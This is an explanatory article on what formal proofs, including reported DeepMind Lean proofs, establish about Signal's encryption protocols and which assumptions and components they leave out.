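The quantum result covers only part of what Signal designed to resist quantum computers. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, writes that some of the proofs account for a quantum attacker but that they do not fully establish post-quantum security. anoni.net reports only a proof that adding SPQR, the post-quantum ratchet, leaves Signal no weaker than the Double Ratchet alone. DeepMind has not proved that SPQR does its main job, which is to let a conversation recover after someone with a quantum computer steals its keys.

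### Authentication

In Said and Morio's authentication theorem, if Bob's phone completes a handshake with Alice, then Alice's phone had earlier completed its side of a handshake with Bob, using the same keys and arriving at the same SK. The theorem does not cover cases where, before Bob's phone finished, the attacker had stolen Alice's identity key, stolen Bob's signed prekey, or become able to break Diffie–Hellman.

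Someone who steals the private half of Bob's signed prekey can pose as Alice to Bob. Any impostor can choose an ephemeral key and SS, as Alice's phone would, and so compute everything in SK except DH1. DH1 combines Alice's identity key with Bob's signed prekey, and anyone who has one of the two private keys and the other public key can compute it. The thief has Bob's private key and can get Alice's public identity key.

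The reverse attack, in which someone steals Alice's identity key and tries to pose as Bob to her, fails because DH2 requires either Bob's private identity key or the ephemeral key that Alice's phone has just generated. The Beneficial AI Foundation's unfinished theorem includes this property, called resistance to key compromise impersonation. A theorem that guaranteed authentication after the theft of any single key would still be false, so the strength of an authentication theorem depends on which keys it lets the attacker steal. Anoni.net lists handshake authentication among DeepMind's results but doesn't specify which thefts the theorem permits.

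Said and Morio's theorem also doesn't guarantee that each handshake on Bob's phone matches a different one on Alice's. It would still hold if the attacker sent Bob a copy of Alice's first message and his phone accepted it as a second conversation.

### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

The definition of forward secrecy lets the attacker steal Bob's entire state, but only after he has received the message in question. In a symbolic model, the attacker then learns every expression stored on Bob's phone at that moment. The proof therefore depends on the phone having deleted the old chain key.

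Forward secrecy can also fail because of a small mistake in the handshake. Symbolic Software (2026) gives an example using a model of Signal's older handshake in its tool Verifpal. In the model, a question mark at the end of one line makes Alice's phone stop if the signature on Bob's prekey is wrong. Without the question mark, her phone would accept a malicious server's prekeys, and a later theft of Bob's identity key would reveal SK.

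According to anoni.net, DeepMind's condition for post-compromise security is that, after stealing the current keys, the attacker does not actively interfere with the next key update. Later messages then become secret again. In symbolic terms, the phones exchange new ratchet public keys *aG* and *bG* and mix *abG* into the root key, and no rule derives *abG* from the two public keys alone. An attacker who interferes can choose *x* and replace *bG* with *xG*. Alice's phone then computes *axG*, which the attacker can also compute.

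Even with that condition, post-compromise security may not cover a whole conversation. Said and Morio tried to prove it for everything that two people send each other, and Tamarin found a known attack. Signal's apps can keep more than one session between the same two people, and a thief who has Bob's identity key can open a new session with Alice in his name, even after the old session has recovered. Said and Morio credit Cremers and colleagues with the earlier finding that the Double Ratchet gives post-compromise security within a session but not across a whole conversation. If DeepMind's theorem is about a single session, as the reported condition suggests, it is consistent with this attack but doesn't rule it out.

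### What perfect cryptography leaves out

A symbolic theorem doesn't establish how well the actual bytes hide a message. If Signal switched to a cipher that revealed the first letter of every text, the model would still contain `enc(m, k)` and the same rules, so every theorem would remain true. The theorems would also remain true if the key were so short that an attacker could guess it within a million tries, because the attacker in the model either has a key or doesn't, and no rule allows guessing.

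Said and Morio point to work by Jackson showing that models of elliptic curves can also miss attacks when their simplified algebra leaves out certain unusual points. On the curve that Signal uses, for example, the Diffie–Hellman calculation gives zero for a few points, whatever the private key is. An attacker who sends one of these points in place of a public key knows the result in advance. A symbolic model doesn't include these points unless somebody adds them.

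Because of these omissions, DeepMind also proved computational theorems, though only for attackers with conventional computers. Symbolic theorems are still useful because many attacks on protocols don't break any cryptography. They exploit a missing check, a key the program should have deleted, or a message it accepts in the wrong place, and a symbolic model can represent all of these.

### Earlier symbolic analyses and the link to machine code

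Researchers had analysed most parts of Signal's design symbolically before DeepMind, but usually one part at a time. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues covered PQXDH without the ratchets. Their authentication result, like Said and Morio's, excludes an attacker who can break Diffie–Hellman before the handshake. Cremers and colleagues modelled a simplified Double Ratchet and how Signal's apps manage sessions, but left out the handshake. They thought a complete model would be too much for Tamarin to verify automatically. Linker and colleagues combined the older handshake with the Double Ratchet and proved that messages stay secret, but didn't allow for messages that arrive out of order. Said and Morio included PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and late messages, but their new secrecy theorems cover only the handshake key.

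Post-compromise security has been especially hard for automated tools to handle because it depends on how the keys change over time. In *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026), seven of 13 participants weren't sure how well ProVerif supports it. But the same study cites a recent, highly automated ProVerif analysis that proved post-compromise security for a model of the Double Ratchet.

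DeepMind's team also found 15 gaps and errors in a previous academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, according to Antipov, who doesn't name the analysis or say whether it was symbolic. These were not errors in Signal's code.

DeepMind mainly adds to this work a connection to a real program. A theorem about a model of Signal protects Alice and Bob only if the program follows the model's rules. Said and Morio's model has 14 rules, and Tamarin checks its four main properties in less than a minute on a laptop. Antipov reports that the harness DeepMind verified has about 140,000 machine instructions, or 560 kilobytes of code.

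Said and Morio tested this by monitoring Signal's desktop app as it ran and checking each step against their model. When they removed the signature check from `process_prekey_bundle`, the monitor detected the change. But a monitor can find only faults that occur while it is running, whereas DeepMind's proofs cover every run of the harness. The proofs can also distinguish between two versions of the code that have the same design. When the DeepMind team restored two old bugs, its agents proved that each broke a symbolic theorem, according to EconoTimes.

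The nearest earlier result for a messaging app concerns WhatsApp. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) used CryptoBap to extract a symbolic model from the app's compiled code. Tamarin and ProVerif verified forward secrecy for two people who start a session and exchange messages. Post-compromise security failed against a "clone attacker", who copies a phone's state and uses the copy to take part in the conversation. ProVerif found the violation automatically, whereas Tamarin needed 303 proof steps chosen by hand.

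The WhatsApp study is another reason to be cautious about DeepMind's claim to be first, since it also connected a widely used messenger's machine code to a security property. However, when its model included the program's reads and writes to memory, it came to about 2,600 lines, and neither tool finished analysing it. The study therefore used a version without explicit memory operations, which could miss a bug in how the app stores its keys. DeepMind's semantics includes memory, and Lean only has to check the proof that the agents wrote, not search for one.

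## Theorems about attackers with limited computing power

In the computational model, a message is a string of bytes, as it is on a real network, and the attacker is any program with a limited running time. This attacker can guess keys, look for statistical patterns and send unusual curve points. Some guesses will succeed by luck, so a theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's chance of winning instead of ruling it out entirely.

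### The secrecy game

Cryptographers define secrecy with a game. A referee runs Alice's and Bob's phones, while the attacker controls the network between them.

1. The attacker delivers, alters or drops messages, and may ask the referee for keys, which represents stealing them.
2. The attacker picks two texts of the same length, such as "meet at six" and "meet at ten".
3. The referee flips a coin to choose one of them, and Alice's phone encrypts it.
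4. The attacker may go on as in step 1, then guesses which text it was.

Someone who ignores the messages and guesses is right half the time. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between their chance of being right and 1/2. If Signal used a cipher that revealed the first letter of every text, the attacker could pick two texts with different first letters and be right every time. A symbolic model can't detect this flaw.

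The rules forbid the attacker from stealing anything that would reveal the answer, such as the message key before Bob's phone has used and deleted it. These rules correspond to the lists of exceptions in symbolic theorems.

### From an attack on Signal to an attack on Diffie–Hellman

Cryptographers can't prove that this game is hard to win without assuming that certain primitives are hard to break. Under that assumption, they prove that the protocol is hard to break too. For Diffie–Hellman, they often use the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, that no efficient program given *aG* and *bG* can tell the shared point *abG* from a random point.

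Suppose a program called Eve wins the secrecy game. A cryptographer could use Eve to build another program, the solver, that breaks the assumption. The solver receives *aG*, *bG* and a point *Z*, and has to decide whether *Z* is *abG* or random. It acts as the referee in a game with Eve:

- it presents *aG* as Alice's new ratchet public key and *bG* as Bob's;
- it uses *Z* wherever the phones would have computed *abG*;
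- it generates all the other keys itself, so it can run the rest of the conversation normally.

If *Z* is *abG*, Eve is playing the real game. If *Z* is random, the next root key comes from a value unrelated to anything Eve has seen. Any difference in how often Eve wins therefore helps the solver tell whether *Z* is *abG* or random. This argument, called a *reduction*, turns any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on a primitive that cryptographers have studied for decades.

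A full proof makes many such replacements. It swaps the shared points for random ones, then the outputs of the KDF, and finally the encrypted texts for encryptions of zeros. By then nothing that Eve sees depends on the coin, so her chance of winning is exactly 1/2. If *W0* is her chance in the real game and *W1*, *W2* and so on are her chances after each replacement, then:

```
|W0 - 1/2|  <=  |W0 - W1| + |W1 - W2| + ... + |Wn-1 - Wn|,   where Wn = 1/2
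```

Each term on the right is at most the chance of breaking one use of one primitive. The table adds up these terms for a conversation of 10,000 messages that changes direction 1,000 times. All the numbers are invented.

| Primitive | Largest change from one replacement | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman | 10^-30 | 1,000 | 10^-27 |
| KDF | 10^-32 | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10^-28 |
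| Cipher | 10^-33 | 10,000 | 10^-29 |
| Limit on the attacker's advantage | | | 1.12 × 10^-27 |

The limit grows with use. If the attacker could choose any of a billion such conversations to attack, a simple proof would multiply the limit by a billion, to about 10^-18, which is still tiny. But one weak primitive can make the limit useless. If the cipher's figure were 10^-6 instead of 10^-33, the cipher's total would be 0.01, and the theorem would not rule out an advantage of one percentage point.

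A reduction can also end at another protocol. The proof in *Proteus* (2026), a design for keeping the logs on people's devices private, changes the design in small steps that an attacker can't notice. One step reorganises the messages, and another drops the fixed times at which keys change. The last version is identical to the Double Ratchet, so the design inherits the Double Ratchet's security. *Proteus* also states that every security proof of the Double Ratchet needs at least the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. That claim is slightly too strong, because some proofs instead assume that nobody can compute *abG*, even with the help of a device that recognises the right answer, and treat the KDF as a perfectly random function.

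### The results for conventional computers

DeepMind's computational theorems cover PQXDH combined with the Triple Ratchet. EconoTimes reports that they address four properties "under stated assumptions about cryptographic primitives", but doesn't list the assumptions or give numerical limits. The table therefore describes the textbook version of each game and the assumptions a proof on paper would normally use. DeepMind's definitions may differ in detail.

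| Property | How the attacker wins | Thefts the game allows | Usual assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message confidentiality | Guesses which of two texts Alice's phone encrypted | None that reveals the message key | Diffie–Hellman and KDF outputs look random; the cipher hides the text |
| Message authenticity | Gets Bob's phone to accept a message that Alice's phone never sent | None that reveals the message key | As above, and nobody without the key can produce a valid ciphertext |
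| Forward secrecy | Guesses which text an earlier message contained | Everything on either phone, after Bob's phone has decrypted the message | As for confidentiality, and nobody can forge the signatures on prekeys |
| Post-compromise security | Guesses which text a later message contained | Everything on a phone, before the update that restores secrecy | As for confidentiality, and KDF outputs look random even to someone who has the old root key |

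Even for authenticity, no theorem could put an attacker's chance of success at zero, because the attacker might guess correctly. If every message carries a 64-bit tag that Bob's phone checks before accepting the message, a random guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being right, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

ML-KEM does not appear in the table. Diffie–Hellman can be enough to keep the keys secret from an attacker with a conventional computer, so a proof of confidentiality doesn't have to assume that ML-KEM is also secure.

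These games are about the abstract protocol, but the limits on the attacker's advantage also apply to the harness if every run of the harness matches a run of the protocol.

The restriction to conventional computers matters because Shor's algorithm, run on a large quantum computer, would break Diffie–Hellman. The theorems would remain true, since they only limit the attacker's advantage if the primitives are hard to break, but that condition would no longer hold. In the invented example, the best available figure for Diffie–Hellman would rise from 10^-30 to 1, and its total to 1,000. No probability is greater than 1, so the limit would rule nothing out.

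### Why recovery depends on the next key update

According to anoni.net, post-compromise security holds only if the attacker does not interfere with the next key update. The standard proof for the Double Ratchet, which *Triple Ratchet* (Dodis, Jost and colleagues, 2025) reduces to two steps, shows why.

In the earlier example, a thief copies Bob's keys just after he sends message 6. Here *b* is the private ratchet key that the thief copies, *a* is the new one that Alice's phone uses for message 7, and *b'* is the one that Bob's phone generates when it receives that message.

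```
message 7 depends on  abG    the thief has b and sees aG, so can compute it
message 8 depends on  ab'G   the thief has neither a nor b'
```

The proof has to show that *ab'G* looks random to the thief. The solver receives *aG* and *b'G* from outside, so it doesn't know *a*. It still has to produce message 7 correctly, because the thief can decrypt that message and would notice a mistake. It can do this because it knows *b*, and *abG* equals *b(aG)*. For message 8, it uses the point *Z* in place of *ab'G*. If the thief could tell the difference, the solver would have broken the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The KDF then derives a new root key from the old one and the shared point. The thief has the old root key but not the shared point, so the new key looks random to them.

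The argument fails if the thief replaces *b'G* with their own key. Any proof would have to assume that this doesn't happen, because the attack works.

The condition applies only to the next update. Once the phones have completed an honest exchange, the attacker can go back to altering messages but no longer has the keys to forge one that either phone will accept. An attacker who does insert their own keys has to keep relaying the conversation, because otherwise the two phones are left with different keys and can't decrypt each other's messages.

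Recovery also takes longer if the thief copies both phones at once. If Alice's phone has already received message 6, it has generated *a*, so the thief gets both *a* and *b* and can read message 8. The first safe message is number 9, for which Alice's phone generates another key. If malware stays on a phone and copies every new key, the session never recovers.

### What the theorem about SPQR leaves out

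A theorem like DeepMind's, that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet, has a fairly simple proof on paper. Suppose an attacker could tell the combined message keys from random ones. They could then attack the Double Ratchet alone by running SPQR with keys of their own choosing, combining its output with a Double Ratchet key, and applying the same method to the result. So if the Double Ratchet's keys look random, the combined keys do too.

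This argument doesn't require SPQR to be secure. If SPQR returned zero every time, or published all its own keys, the combined keys would still be as safe as the Double Ratchet's. The theorem therefore can't show that SPQR adds any protection.

The proof does rule out one kind of harm, in which new code weakens old code, for instance by exposing a secret that both use. If both ratchets started from SK itself instead of from separate keys, a fault that revealed SPQR's starting key would also reveal the Double Ratchet's. Signal added SPQR to an app that already protected people well, so it is useful to prove that the addition did no damage.

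Signal built SPQR to do more than this. Connell and Schmidt write that SPQR on its own provably gives forward secrecy and post-compromise security against quantum computers, but they are describing the design. To prove the same about the compiled code, researchers would need to reverse the argument by assuming that the attacker can compute every Double Ratchet key and showing that the SPQR keys still become secret again after a theft. They would also have to let the attacker use a quantum computer and assume that ML-KEM resists it.

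The condition on recovery would also be harder to meet. The Double Ratchet can recover when the conversation next changes direction, but one SPQR exchange takes at least 38 messages from one person and 34 from the other, by Connell and Schmidt's figures. A thief with the current keys could tamper with the chunks at any time during the exchange, so the theorem would probably have to assume that the thief leaves dozens of messages alone.

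### Recording now and decrypting later

Suppose an attacker records everything that Alice and Bob send each other in 2026 and gets a large quantum computer in 2040, but never steals any keys.

The attacker starts with the handshake, where they still lack SS, the ML-KEM secret, and so can't compute SK. DeepMind's symbolic theorem on handshake secrecy covers this case, but it assumes ML-KEM can't be broken, so it doesn't bound the probability that the attacker breaks it.

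To read the messages, the attacker can solve every Diffie–Hellman exchange, but each new root key also depends on the previous one, and the first depends on SK. Without SK, the attacker can't start the calculation. Signal described this protection in workshop slides about PQXDH, with one exception: "Unless they compromise one of the devices". The argument is convincing, and Dodis and colleagues cite three analyses that prove the design of PQXDH protects recorded traffic. But the reported computational theorems about messages cover attackers with conventional computers, so they don't prove that a secret SK keeps the messages secret from this attacker.

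Suppose the attacker also copied Bob's keys once, halfway through the conversation. Most earlier messages should stay secret, because the phones had already deleted their keys and nobody knows how to run the KDF backwards efficiently, even with a quantum computer. The Double Ratchet can't protect messages sent after the theft from a quantum computer, so only SPQR can protect them, once it has brought in enough new secrets.

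| Part of the recorded conversation | What protects it from the quantum computer | What DeepMind is reported to have proved |
|---|---|---|
| The handshake key SK | SS, sent under ML-KEM | It stays secret, in the symbolic model |
| Messages, if nobody steals keys | SK and the KDF | They stay secret from conventional computers |
| Messages before a theft | Deleted keys and the KDF | They stay secret from conventional computers |
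| Messages after a theft | SPQR | Adding SPQR doesn't weaken the Double Ratchet |

The last row requires an attacker who records the traffic, copies keys during the conversation, and later gets a quantum computer. Someone who records traffic in bulk will rarely have copied keys from the phones as well. A thief who takes Bob's phone in 2040 can't get the old keys if the phone has deleted them. For most people, the handshake's protection matters more than SPQR, which is for people whose phones are likely targets.

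### Comparison with proofs on paper

Dodis and colleagues set out to prove more about the Triple Ratchet than DeepMind did, but they studied a design instead of a program. They aimed for "hybrid" security, which means that the protocol is at least as secure as before and also resists quantum computers. DeepMind's theorem about SPQR corresponds roughly to the first half of that aim.

The proof by Dodis and colleagues builds on work by Alwen, Coretti and Dodis, who separated the Double Ratchet into parts. One part, continuous key agreement, supplies new shared secrets as the conversation goes back and forth. Another derives a key for each message. The Triple Ratchet has two continuous key agreements, one based on Diffie–Hellman and one on a post-quantum method, and they advance at different speeds. Dodis and colleagues therefore count two kinds of epoch. A Diffie–Hellman epoch may last for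 a single turn in the conversation, while a post-quantum epoch lasts until enough chunks have arrived. The same definition of security applies to both, with a different rule for when an epoch ends. They can therefore state how soon a session recovers after an attacker steals its secrets, both for an attacker with a conventional computer and for one with a quantum computer.

In the Triple Ratchet, one ratchet can advance without the other, so each has its own root key, and the phone combines only the message keys. Apple's PQ3, the protocol behind iMessage, can mix both kinds of secret into one root key because its two ratchets advance together.

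One of the authors, Rolfe Schmidt, works at Signal, but the protocol in the paper differs slightly from the one on people's phones. The authors designed a new post-quantum method, Katana, which cuts the combined size of a public key and ciphertext from 2,272 bytes to 1,416. SPQR uses standard ML-KEM. The authors state their way of combining ratchets for any two continuous key agreements, so it could apply to SPQR if someone showed that SPQR meets the conditions.

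Proofs about Apple's protocol, PQ3, have a similar gap. To save data, PQ3 sends a new post-quantum key only about every 50 messages. Dodis and colleagues point out that one published analysis assumes a new key with every step of the ratchet. Another, checked by computer, accounts for the less frequent keys but not for the repeated copies of a key that a phone sends while the other person is offline. DeepMind's proofs start from the bytes of a real program, so they can't simplify its behaviour in this way.

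Proofs on paper can also contain mistakes that experts miss. While designing Katana, Dodis and colleagues found the same error in two earlier security proofs of similar methods, one of them in the paper that Dodis had written with Alwen and Coretti. It lay in the step that let the solver compute *abG* from *b* without knowing *a*. Post-quantum methods of this type add small random errors to their calculations, so the two sides don't get exactly the same value. Slightly simplified, Alice's phone holds a secret *sA* and an error *eA*, Bob's holds *sB* and *eB*, and hers recovers the new shared secret plus some noise:

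```
noise = eA·sB - eB·sA + (one more small error)
```

Alice's phone removes the noise by rounding. But a thief who has stolen *sA* and *eA* can calculate the noise too. The noise depends on *sB*, which Bob's phone reuses as its next private key, so the thief learns a little about a key that the proof treated as completely unknown. The solver can't imitate this noise without *sB*, so the reduction fails, and for some choices of parameters the method is insecure. Dodis and colleagues repaired the proof with a newer assumption that allows for such hints. The error never affected Signal, because SPQR generates a separate ML-KEM key pair for each exchange.

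Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with that gap. Researchers outside DeepMind are also formalising such games in Lean. The Beneficial AI Foundation's formalisation of PQXDH defines the decisional Diffie–Hellman game and the attacker's advantage using VCV-io, a Lean library for cryptographic proofs.

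## Code the proofs assume to work

DeepMind's theorems apply to a conversation between Alice and Bob only if some assumptions that the agents did not prove are true. The cryptographic primitives must be implemented correctly, the phones must generate unpredictable keys, Alice and Bob must have each other's real identity keys, and each must use only one device. If any of these assumptions is false, the theorems are still mathematically correct, but some of them no longer apply to the conversation.

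### The cryptographic primitives

When the harness calls a primitive, such as the function that checks a signature, the proof relies on a specification of what the function returns for given inputs instead of following the instructions inside it. anoni.net reports that these specifications have no proof of their own. For machine code, a specification normally also has to rule out changes to the rest of memory. If a cipher wrote one byte too many, it could overwrite a ratchet key stored next to its output, and code that the agents had proved correct would then use the wrong key.

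The computational theorems also assume that the primitives are hard to break. For Diffie–Hellman, the two assumptions are:

- hardness: nobody who sees only *aG* and *bG* can efficiently tell *abG* from a random point;
- correctness: given *a* and *bG*, the code returns *abG*.

Diffie–Hellman is secure only if the code is correct and the mathematical problem is hard. Flawless code would give no protection if a mathematician found a fast way to compute *a* from *aG*, and the problem's hardness wouldn't help if the code returned the wrong point. Researchers can prove that code is correct, but they believe the problem is hard mainly because decades of attempts to break Diffie–Hellman with conventional computers have failed. The symbolic theorems treat the cryptography as perfect, but they still depend on the code being correct.

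The table gives an invented fault for each of the operations that Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* lists in a handshake.

| Operation | Fault in the code | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Accepts every signature | Forward secrecy of the handshake, since a malicious server can supply its own prekeys |
| Diffie–Hellman | Always returns the same point | Handshake authentication, since anyone can pose as Alice to Bob, and recovery through the Double Ratchet |
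| ML-KEM | Always returns the same secret | Protection of recorded handshakes from a future quantum computer |
| Key derivation | Ignores the new Diffie–Hellman value when it updates the root key | Recovery through the Double Ratchet |
| Decryption | Skips the check of the message's tag | Message authenticity |

Alice and Bob would not notice any of these faults. Both phones run the same library, so they would derive the same weak keys, and every message would arrive as usual.

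### Verified code for curves and ML-KEM

Programmers would catch faults as crude as these by comparing the code's output with published test values. The bugs that survive testing tend to affect rare inputs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* includes a function, simplified from ML-KEM, that finds the remainder when *x* is divided by 3,329 without performing a slow division:

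```
quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
result   = x - quotient * 3329
```

The symbol `>> 32` means dividing by 2^32 and dropping the fraction. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32/3,329, rounded up. If a programmer had rounded it down instead, the function would return 3,329 instead of 0 when *x* is 3,329, but it would still be right for every other *x* it has to handle, from 0 to 6,657. A tester could try all 6,658 values here, but not all the values of a 255-bit number on Signal's curve, whereas a theorem covers every value in both cases.

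The function comes from a project in which Microsoft's researchers and their collaborators verified the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, and found minor flaws. Including experimental code for other algorithms, they have verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. They also proved a limit on how often ML-KEM fails even when the code is correct. Decryption can return the wrong secret because of the random errors built into the method, so a specification that says it always returns the right one is slightly false. For the version of ML-KEM whose key and ciphertext sizes match SPQR's, the chance is less than 1 in 2^164 according to the official standard, so users will almost certainly never see it happen.

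The proofs for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, don't cover the ML-KEM code in Signal. Signal uses libcrux, which has its own proofs about Rust source code. Those proofs are better evidence for Signal, as long as they cover the functions that libsignal and spqr call. Libraries like these often contain several versions of an algorithm for different processors, and there is no mention in the news coverage of which one the harness uses.

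For its elliptic-curve arithmetic, libsignal uses a Rust library called curve25519-dalek. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* describes a project to verify it in Lean. The library works with numbers modulo 2^255 − 19 and stores each one in five pieces of about 51 bits:

```
a = a0 + a1*2^51 + a2*2^102 + a3*2^153 + a4*2^204
```

Multiplying two such numbers produces pieces that are too large, so the code carries the excess from each piece into the next. It multiplies the overflow from the last piece by 19 and adds it to the first, because 2^255 equals 19 modulo 2^255 − 19. If the code lost a carry in some rare case, it would compute the wrong point for only a few keys. A correctness theorem for multiplication rules this out by stating that the five pieces of the result always represent the product of the two inputs.

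The project was unfinished in June 2026. Its researchers had chosen a subset of the library's functions that they consider sufficient for typical uses, and they were tracking each one from informal description to formal specification to proof. The automatic checks still allowed `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept a statement whose proof is missing. The project covers the library's 64-bit "serial" version, which the library normally selects on 64-bit ARM processors, so DeepMind's harness probably uses that version. But the researchers sometimes modify the Rust code so that Aeneas can translate it, and Signal keeps its own modified copy of the library, so somebody would have to check that the differences don't matter.

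Even a finished proof would not plug directly into DeepMind's. Put simply, the two projects fit together like this:

```
DeepMind assumes:      machine code      computes curve multiplication
The project proves:    Lean translation  computes curve multiplication
Nobody has proved:     machine code      matches the Lean translation
```

The last line covers the tools that translate Rust into Lean and the Rust compiler, which DeepMind's approach otherwise removes the need to trust. Researchers could make the missing connection with a verified Rust compiler, or they could skip the translation and prove the machine code of each primitive correct using DeepMind's description of the processor. Amazon's proof about its AES-XTS routine shows that the second option is feasible for a primitive. Both projects use Lean, which helps, but their definitions of the curve would also have to agree. Connecting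 the libcrux proofs would take more work because they are in F*.

As published, the proofs about primitives are therefore separate evidence that DeepMind's assumptions are more likely to be true, but they don't remove any of those assumptions. They also leave out the code for Signal's message cipher and for the hash function in its key derivation. This gap may close soon because AI agents now write such proofs quickly. Verifying one layer of ML-KEM originally took the SymCrypt researchers about six months, while an agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm, plus a few days of human review.

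### Key generation and randomness

DeepMind's paper excludes key generation, EconoTimes reports. When Bob signs up for Signal, his app generates his identity key pair, and the private half stays on his device (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). His phone also generates the prekeys, and both phones keep generating new ratchet keys during a conversation. It is unclear from the news coverage whether DeepMind excluded all of this code or only the code that generates keys before the conversation starts.

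To generate a key, a phone gets random bytes from its operating system and computes a key pair from them. The computation is ordinary arithmetic, so proofs like those for curve25519-dalek and ML-KEM can cover it. But no theorem about libsignal can show that the bytes are unpredictable, because libsignal runs the same way if they aren't. A security proof has to assume that they are unpredictable. Symbolic models do this by treating a new private key as a symbol that the attacker has never seen, and computational models do it by treating every possible value of the random bytes as equally likely.

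This assumption has failed in practice. From 2006 to 2008, the Linux distribution Debian shipped a version of the OpenSSL library in which a programmer had accidentally removed almost all the randomness from key generation. Only the process ID still varied, so there were about 32,768 possible keys for each type of key and computer. An attacker could generate them all in advance and look up any affected user's private key. The cryptographic algorithms and the code that used the keys were unaffected.

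In Signal, the damage would depend on which keys the attacker could predict. If they could predict Bob's identity key, they could pose as Bob. If Alice's identity key was generated securely but a faulty update later made her phone's random numbers predictable, the attacker could work out her ephemeral key and the post-quantum secret SS when she started a conversation with Bob. From these they could compute every input to the handshake key except DH1, which combines her identity key with Bob's signed prekey. The handshake key would stay secret at first, but the handshake would have lost its forward secrecy, because an attacker who stole Alice's identity key a year later could compute DH1 and decrypt her first message.

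Predictable ratchet keys do no harm while the root key is secret, but they prevent the Double Ratchet from recovering after a theft. Either private key is enough to compute each shared point *abG*, so a thief who has copied the root key needs to predict the keys of only one phone. If Bob's random numbers are predictable, the thief can keep reading messages in both directions, however good Alice's are. A thief who copied the internal state of Bob's random number generator along with his keys could also predict his new keys, and so keep reading, until the operating system mixed in fresh randomness.

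### Real identity keys

DeepMind's theorems assume that identity keys are genuine. But Alice's phone gets Bob's key from Signal's server, and a compromised server could return a false one (Hess 2026, *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*).

Suppose an attacker called Mallory controls the server. She gives Alice and Bob her own key in place of each other's. Each of them then has an encrypted conversation with Mallory, who decrypts each message, reads it, and encrypts it again for the other person. In Yen's example, she also changes the place of a coffee date. Both conversations can satisfy all of DeepMind's theorems, because each is secure between the two people whose keys it uses. But all four properties fail between Alice and Bob, and according to Symbolic Software (2026), no amount of cryptographic ratcheting can prevent this.

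Alice and Bob can test the assumption by comparing safety numbers, which their phones compute from both identity keys. They don't have to do this before their first message, because the theorems require the keys to be real but don't require Alice to know that they are. If the numbers match a month later, and neither key has changed in the meantime, the assumption also held for the messages they had already sent.

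Few people compare numbers with all their contacts, and in August 2026 Signal introduced an automatic check. Signal logs every change to its directory of keys, and nobody can rewrite old entries in the log unnoticed. Yen compares the log to a post office ledger to which a clerk adds a page in permanent ink whenever somebody's address changes. The clerk also publishes a new alphabetical index with each page, so people don't have to leaf through the whole ledger.

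Alice's phone looks up Bob's key in the log, and Bob's phone checks that his own entry is correct. If Mallory adds a false key for Bob, his phone can detect it. She could avoid detection by showing Alice and Bob different logs, so outside auditors check that everyone sees the same one. There are three auditors, according to Hess, whose company, Trail of Bits, wrote its auditing software from scratch instead of using Signal's.

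The check can detect a swapped key but doesn't prevent the swap, so Mallory might read some messages before Bob's phone finds the false entry. The log also connects a key to a phone number or username, not to a person. If someone takes over Bob's number and registers it on another phone, the log correctly records the new key. Alice's app can warn her that Bob's safety number has changed, but she has to find out why.

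Antipov writes that DeepMind's team did not evaluate how this feature works in the finished app. A successful check gives Alice a reason to believe the theorems' assumption holds for her conversation with Bob, but she also has to trust the auditors and the code that performs the check.

### One device per person

According to anoni.net, the machine-code theorems apply only when each person uses a single device. The site doesn't mention this restriction for the theorems about the abstract protocol, so some of those may be more general.

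Many people use Signal on a computer as well as a phone, and the devices don't share a session. If Alice has a phone and a laptop, and Bob has a phone and a tablet, Alice's phone encrypts each message three times, once for each of Bob's devices and once for her laptop. The four devices form six pairs, each with its own ratchets. A theorem about two devices may well hold for every pair, but that doesn't prove the conversation as a whole is secure.

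The conversation is secret only if every device on the list belongs to Alice or Bob. To link a tablet, Bob uses his phone to scan a QR code on the tablet's screen, and the phone then sends the tablet his encrypted identity key. If an attacker tricks him into scanning a code for their own device, Alice's phone will start sending that device a copy of every message over a session that is still secure. Antipov mentions an attack of this kind, which adds a stranger's device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography.

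Extra devices also weaken forward secrecy. Suppose Bob leaves his tablet switched off for two weeks. His phone receives Alice's messages, decrypts them and deletes the keys. The tablet still holds the old chain key from which it would derive the keys for its own copies. Because it never replies, Alice's phone gets no new ratchet key from it and encrypts all those copies under a single chain. A thief who has recorded the traffic and then takes the tablet can read everything Alice's phone sent Bob in those two weeks, even though Bob has already read those messages on his phone and may have deleted them there. A theorem about forward secrecy can still hold, because it covers only messages that a device has already received.

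## Parts of Signal outside the proofs

Suppose Alice and Bob already have a session, and Alice types "meet at six" on her phone. The text passes through her keyboard, her Signal app, Signal's servers and Bob's app before he reads it on his screen. DeepMind's theorems cover the encryption and decryption steps on this path. In the table, "proved" means proved for the harness, the small program that stood in for the app.

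| Step | What handles it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alice types the text | Keyboard and operating system | Outside |
| Her phone finds Bob's session and loads its keys | App | Outside |
| Her phone derives a message key and encrypts the text | libsignal and spqr | Proved, with the primitives and random numbers assumed |
| Her phone hides her name from the server | Sealed sender code in libsignal | Outside |
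| The server forwards the message | Signal's servers | Proved that a hostile server can't read or forge it; the servers' other protocols are outside |
| Bob's phone uncovers Alice's name | Sealed sender code in libsignal | Outside |
| Bob's phone checks and decrypts the message | libsignal and spqr | Proved, with the same assumptions |
| Bob's phone saves the text and the new keys | App | Outside |
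| Bob reads the text | App and operating system | Outside |

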